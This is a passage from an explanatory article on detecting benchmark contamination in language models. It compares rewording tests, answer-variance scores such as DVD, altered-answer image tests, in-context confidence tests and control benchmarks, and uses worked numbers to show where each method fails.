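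### Comparing scores on original and rewritten items

A tester who lacks the training corpus can reword the benchmark and check whether the model does worse on the new version. A model that can solve the baker problem should still solve it when it is reworded, but a model that recites an answer memorised from the original wording may fail.

*ConStat* (2024), by Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, is a statistical test that compares a model's scores on the original benchmark and on a second set of questions. The second set can be a rewording of the benchmark, newly generated items of the same kind, or another benchmark for the same task. Because the second set may be harder, the test also compares the model's scores on both sets with those of reference models. *PaCoST* (2024) uses the model's confidence instead of its correctness. It rewrites each question, measures the model's confidence in its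 answer to each version, and tests whether confidence is higher on the originals.

A test of this kind assumes that the model trained on the original wording. Suppose a clean model scores 40% on every version of a benchmark, and training on one wording adds 25 points on that wording and 19 on any other, roughly the average gains Opoku and Banahene measured on GSM8K.

| Wording in the training data | Score on the original | Score on the tester's rewording | Gap |
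|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| The original | 65% | 59% | +6 |
| Some other rewording | 59% | 59% | 0 |
| The tester's rewording | 59% | 65% | −6 |

In the third row, the benchmark score is 19 points too high, but the gap is zero, as it would be for a clean model. The model is familiar with the question but not with the original wording or the tester's, so it benefits equally on both versions. Even in the second row, where the assumption holds, the gap is only six points, although the score is 25 points too high.

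The case in the last row has occurred in practice. The eight Llama 2 models that Xiao and Cheng reanalysed had trained on paraphrases, and they scored 9.1 points lower on the originals than on those paraphrases. A tester who happened to use the same paraphrases would have found a gap in the wrong direction.

Newly written questions make a better comparison than rewordings because no wording of them was in the training data. Those eight models did far worse on new questions of the same kind than on the old ones, whether original or reworded. But new questions don't work as a comparison when training on some of a benchmark's items raises scores on all of them. Olmo 3 gained about 20 points on MuSR mysteries whether or not it had trained on a version of them, so testing it on new mysteries from the same generator would have shown almost no gap.

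### Gaps without contamination

A gap can also appear when nothing has leaked, because models are sensitive to wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on questions from four benchmarks and on several paraphrases of each, written by GPT-4.1-mini. They discarded paraphrases that shared at least 80% of their words with the original or that failed two automatic checks for equal meaning. They also switched off random sampling, so that any change in a model's answer had to come from the wording.

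On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 answered about 398 of 1,040 questions correctly in their original wording. For about 45 of these, its most common result across the paraphrases was not correct. It failed on the original wording of about 46 others but usually succeeded on their paraphrases. These changes nearly cancelled out, so its accuracy moved by only 0.1 points.

Memory of the original wording might explain the 45 losses, but it can't explain the 46 recoveries. Faghih and colleagues conclude that some apparent signs of contamination are really sensitivity to wording. Their experiment shows that a model getting a single question right in one wording and wrong in another is almost no evidence of contamination. Contamination could still have caused the losses, though, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4.1 trained on.

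With these numbers, a gap of less than about two points could easily be chance. If 91 of the 1,040 answers change at random, each equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the net change has a standard deviation of √91, or about 9.5 correct answers, which is 0.9 points.

Bad paraphrases can also create false gaps. When Faghih and colleagues averaged GSM8K scores over the wordings, all 13 models scored 3.3 to 6.4 points lower. These drops need not mean widespread contamination, because human annotators agreed with the automatic check on only 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs they examined. If the other 7.6% of paraphrases had changed the problem, a model with 94% accuracy could lose up to seven points without any contamination.

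Using the most common result across paraphrases instead of the average shrank the drop for every model and turned it into a 1.5-point gain for GPT-3.5. One faulty paraphrase lowers an average but rarely changes a majority, so this result fits the explanation that faulty paraphrases caused the drop, though it would also fit ordinary instability.

Reference models help correct for faults in the rewriting, which should affect all models to some extent. The tester subtracts the reference models' average drop in score from the drop of the model being tested. This works only if the reference models have not trained on the benchmark. If they had all trained on GSM8K too, the subtraction would remove the effect the tester was looking for.

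### What a closed gap can hide

Averages can also hide remaining contamination. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, studied methods that try to stop a contaminated model from reciting memorised answers while it generates text. Researchers usually judge such a method by the gap in average score between the treated model and a clean one. Like the gap between original and rewritten items, this gap is calculated by averaging over questions, so errors can cancel in both.

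Hou and colleagues fine-tuned a clean Llama 2 model on half of the GSM8K test and applied several of these methods. One of them, LNE-blocking, cut the gap in accuracy from 31.9 points to 2.4. They then sampled 50 answers to every question and compared the two models question by question.

The treated model still scored above the clean value on some questions and now scored below it on others. Averaged over the whole benchmark, the excess was 10.4 points and the shortfall 8.4. The overall score was therefore only about two points too high, but individual questions were off by 18.8 points on average.

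The average gap between scores on original and reworded questions could also hide contamination. A model might do better on the original wording of leaked questions but worse on the original wording of others, which it happens to answer better when reworded. The average gap could then be close to zero even though many answers depended on the leak. Comparing the answers question by question would show which ones changed, but not which changes were due to contamination.

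Single answers are too noisy for that kind of comparison. When Hou and colleagues sampled one answer per question from the same clean model twice, the two runs disagreed on 19% of the questions. With 50 answers per question in each run, the share of correct answers per question differed by an average of only 4.1 percentage points. A tester who samples one answer per wording could therefore mistake randomness for an effect of the wording.

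Hou and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of the leaked questions and tested them on the originals. They measured each model's distance from a clean model question by question, giving equal weight to easy and hard questions. Before any treatment, the distance was 0.19 to 0.25 for the three paraphrase-trained models and 0.21 to 0.33 for the models trained on exact copies. Much of the distortion therefore survived the change of wording. LNE-blocking increased the distance for all three paraphrase-trained models, probably because it first has to estimate which questions the model has memorised, which is harder when the model has never seen their exact wording.

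### Measuring how much the answers vary

DVD, a test from Liang and colleagues, samples many answers to the same question from the model and measures how much the probability of the least likely tokens varies from answer to answer. It scores the model's own answers rather than the benchmark's solution, and it does not need a rewritten benchmark.

The tester samples N answers with some randomness. For each answer, the tester finds the k tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability and computes

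D = (1/T) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens), summed over those k tokens

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. Liang and colleagues call D the "synthetic difficulty" and use k = 20 and N = 50. The score is the variance of D across the answers:

DVD = (1/N) Σ (Dⱼ − D̄)²

High variance in D across a model's answers counts as a sign of contamination. The reasoning is that a model trained on a version of the question sometimes reproduces the remembered solution and sometimes departs from it. Answers from memory contain few surprising tokens, so their D is closer to zero. A model that has never seen the question has no remembered solution to reproduce, so its D should vary less from answer to answer.

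Let π be the share of answers that come from memory, and let μ_M and μ_U be the average values of D with and without memory. If D has the same variance σ² within each group of answers, the overall variance is

Var(D) = σ² + π(1 − π)(μ_M − μ_U)²

With invented values of −0.1 for μ_M, −0.3 for μ_U and 0.05 for σ, the variance is 0.0025 when no answers come from memory. It rises fivefold to 0.0125 when half do, but is only 0.0044 when 95% do and 0.0025 again when all do.

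The score should therefore be highest for partly memorised items and low for items that the model always recites. This weakness occurs in practice, because Hou and colleagues found that answers to leaked GSM8K questions tend to collapse onto the model's single most likely answer. Their models had trained on exact copies, and rewording may make such complete recall less common, which would help DVD.

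Liang and colleagues tested DVD on the same fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models and the same two benchmarks where the likelihood scores had given weak or even reversed results. Its AUC ranged from 0.667 to 0.771. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, DVD would detect between 15% and 28% of exposed items at a 5% false positive rate. This makes it useful for comparing groups of items, but not for establishing that a particular item was exposed.

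Min-K%++ scored higher than DVD (0.681 against 0.667) for the largest model on Omni-MATH with all weights trained, which contradicts the paper's claim that DVD beats every other method in every setting. The choice of k also matters. For one model on Omni-MATH, AUC varied between 0.58 and 0.75 as k went from 5 to 35, and was highest at 22, close to the value used in the main experiments.

The SuperGPQA results need extra caution because the reversed likelihood scores may mean that the exposed questions were harder to begin with. If so, answers to them might also have varied more, which would make DVD look better than it is.

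D can also vary for reasons other than memorisation, such as answer length, because it is a sum over 20 tokens divided by the length of the whole answer. If the 20 logarithms add up to −40, D is −0.2 for an answer of 200 tokens and −0.1 for one of 400. A model whose answers vary widely in length will therefore get a high score without remembering anything. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the score is sensitive to length and answer format, and that open-ended questions naturally produce more variation. They recommend calibrating the score separately for each kind of task.

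DVD also needs 50 answers per question, or about 700,000 for the MMLU test set, and the probabilities of the sampled tokens, which many commercial interfaces do not provide. Liang and colleagues simulated contamination only by fine-tuning, and some of their variants had new numbers as well as new words, so they did not measure how well DVD detects pure paraphrases scattered through pretraining.

### Changing the correct answer

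Another approach is to alter a question so that its correct answer changes. If the baker makes 80 rolls instead of 48, the answer changes from 6 to 10, and a model that still outputs 6 is reciting. Unlike a comparison of wordings, this test can work whichever wording the model trained on, as long as it memorised the answer.

Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, applied the idea to models that answer questions about images. For each multiple-choice question, they picked a different option as the new correct answer. GPT-4o described an image that would fit that answer, and an image generator redrew the original with the same outlines. In one example, a speed-limit sign changes from 35 to 45. People then discarded every question that no longer had a clear answer, which left 478 of the 1,500 questions in MMStar, one of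 the two benchmarks they used.

The table gives accuracy on MMStar for two models before and after training on the benchmark. Each range covers six versions of a model, which differ in training method and number of passes.

| Model | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, clean | 37.8% | 69.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, trained on the benchmark | 41.8–54.3% | 33.3–44.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, clean | 62.0% | 78.2% |
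| Qwen2-VL-7B, trained on the benchmark | 78.4–99.0% | 55.0–71.3% |

The clean models did better on the altered images and all the contaminated ones did worse. Park and colleagues therefore flag any model whose accuracy drops, without needing a clean model for comparison.

Because the altered questions are easier, the rule is simple but insensitive. The clean LLaVA model gained 31.5 points on them. If a leak raised its original score by ten points without changing its ability, it would still gain about 21 points and pass. The contaminated models had trained on exact copies of the benchmark items for one to three passes, so the figures show how well the rule detects that kind of contamination.

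Training on paraphrases should produce the same failure if the model learns the answer but not the method. Wei and colleagues' results on WinoGrande suggest this, since their models did worse on an item after training on a nearly identical one with the opposite answer. But a model that has learned the method from a reworded copy will also solve the altered question, so it will pass the test even if it would score lower on unrelated problems than on the benchmark.

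CoDeC (2025), short for Contamination Detection via Context, tests how examples change a model's confidence. The tester measures the model's confidence on a benchmark item, then places other items from the same benchmark before the item and measures again. The examples usually raise confidence on an unfamiliar benchmark, because they show the model what kind of text to expect. They raise it less, or even lower it, if the model has already memorised the benchmark.

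CoDeC still scores the benchmark's own wording, so it depends on wording more than DVD or altered-answer tests do. A model trained on paraphrases may have learned the subject matter but not the benchmark's phrasing, so examples of that phrasing could still help it and make the benchmark look unseen. But if the paraphrases kept the benchmark's format, the examples would help less. Finding out which effect is stronger requires testing models trained on known paraphrases.

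### Fresh and private items

An evaluator can also use questions that the model cannot have trained on, which removes the need to work out what leaked. Yang and colleagues recommend one-time exams and suggest weekly programming contests as a source. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend benchmarks that are continuously refreshed, or that draw their items at random from a growing pool.

Writing new questions is expensive, and Hou and colleagues point out that they can leak as soon as they are released. An evaluator who keeps replacing them also cannot compare a new model with last year's unless someone reruns the old models or shows that the two sets are equally hard. A difference in difficulty that shifts scores by a few points can look like contamination.

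The number of questions matters too. In the opening example, leaking a fifth of the items raised a score from 60% to 68%. An evaluator with a 1,000-item benchmark would need about 300 new questions of equal difficulty to detect that eight-point rise four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Keeping the questions private keeps them useful for longer, but outsiders cannot check them for errors or bias. Testing a commercial model through its public interface also sends the questions to the company that built it, so the evaluator has to trust the company not to train on them.

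Using new questions rules out copies of the questions themselves, but not older semantic duplicates that were written independently. A new contest problem, for example, may need the same algorithm as one from ten years ago. Whether such duplicates should count against the score depends on whether the evaluator wants to know if a model can solve problems of that kind or problems unlike any it has seen.

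Benchmarks that generate their items automatically are cheap to refresh, but the MuSR results show how little this may achieve.

### Control benchmarks

Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same domain alongside the main one. If a new version of a model gains ten points on the main benchmark and none on the second, it has probably learned something specific to the main benchmark. This comparison works whether the training data contained exact copies, paraphrases or similar items, because the evaluator doesn't have to identify them.

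Besides running another test, the main difficulty is finding a suitable control. It has to draw on the same skills as the main benchmark without sharing its format, and the model has to score well above chance on it, or a real improvement may not show. Spiesberger and colleagues' own controls for MuSR and ZebraLogic each failed to meet one of these conditions.

HumanEval was a closer match for MBPP, and training on reworded MBPP items raised Olmo 3's scores on both. The model may well have become better at programming, as an evaluator who saw this would conclude, but the same pattern would appear if both benchmarks had leaked.

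Small control sets also can't reliably detect small changes. HumanEval has 164 tasks, so a score near 50% has a standard error of almost four points. If an evaluator compares only the overall scores of two models, a difference of less than about ten points could be due to chance. Comparing their results task by task would narrow that margin.

An evaluator testing another company's finished model may have no earlier version to compare it with. The evaluator can instead use other models' scores to estimate how results on the main benchmark relate to results on a control benchmark, then check whether this model does better on the main benchmark than its control score predicts. *ConStat* does this when its comparison set is another benchmark. A model can also beat the prediction because its developer worked hard on the skill being tested, so an unusually high score is a reason to investigate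 further but not proof of a leak.
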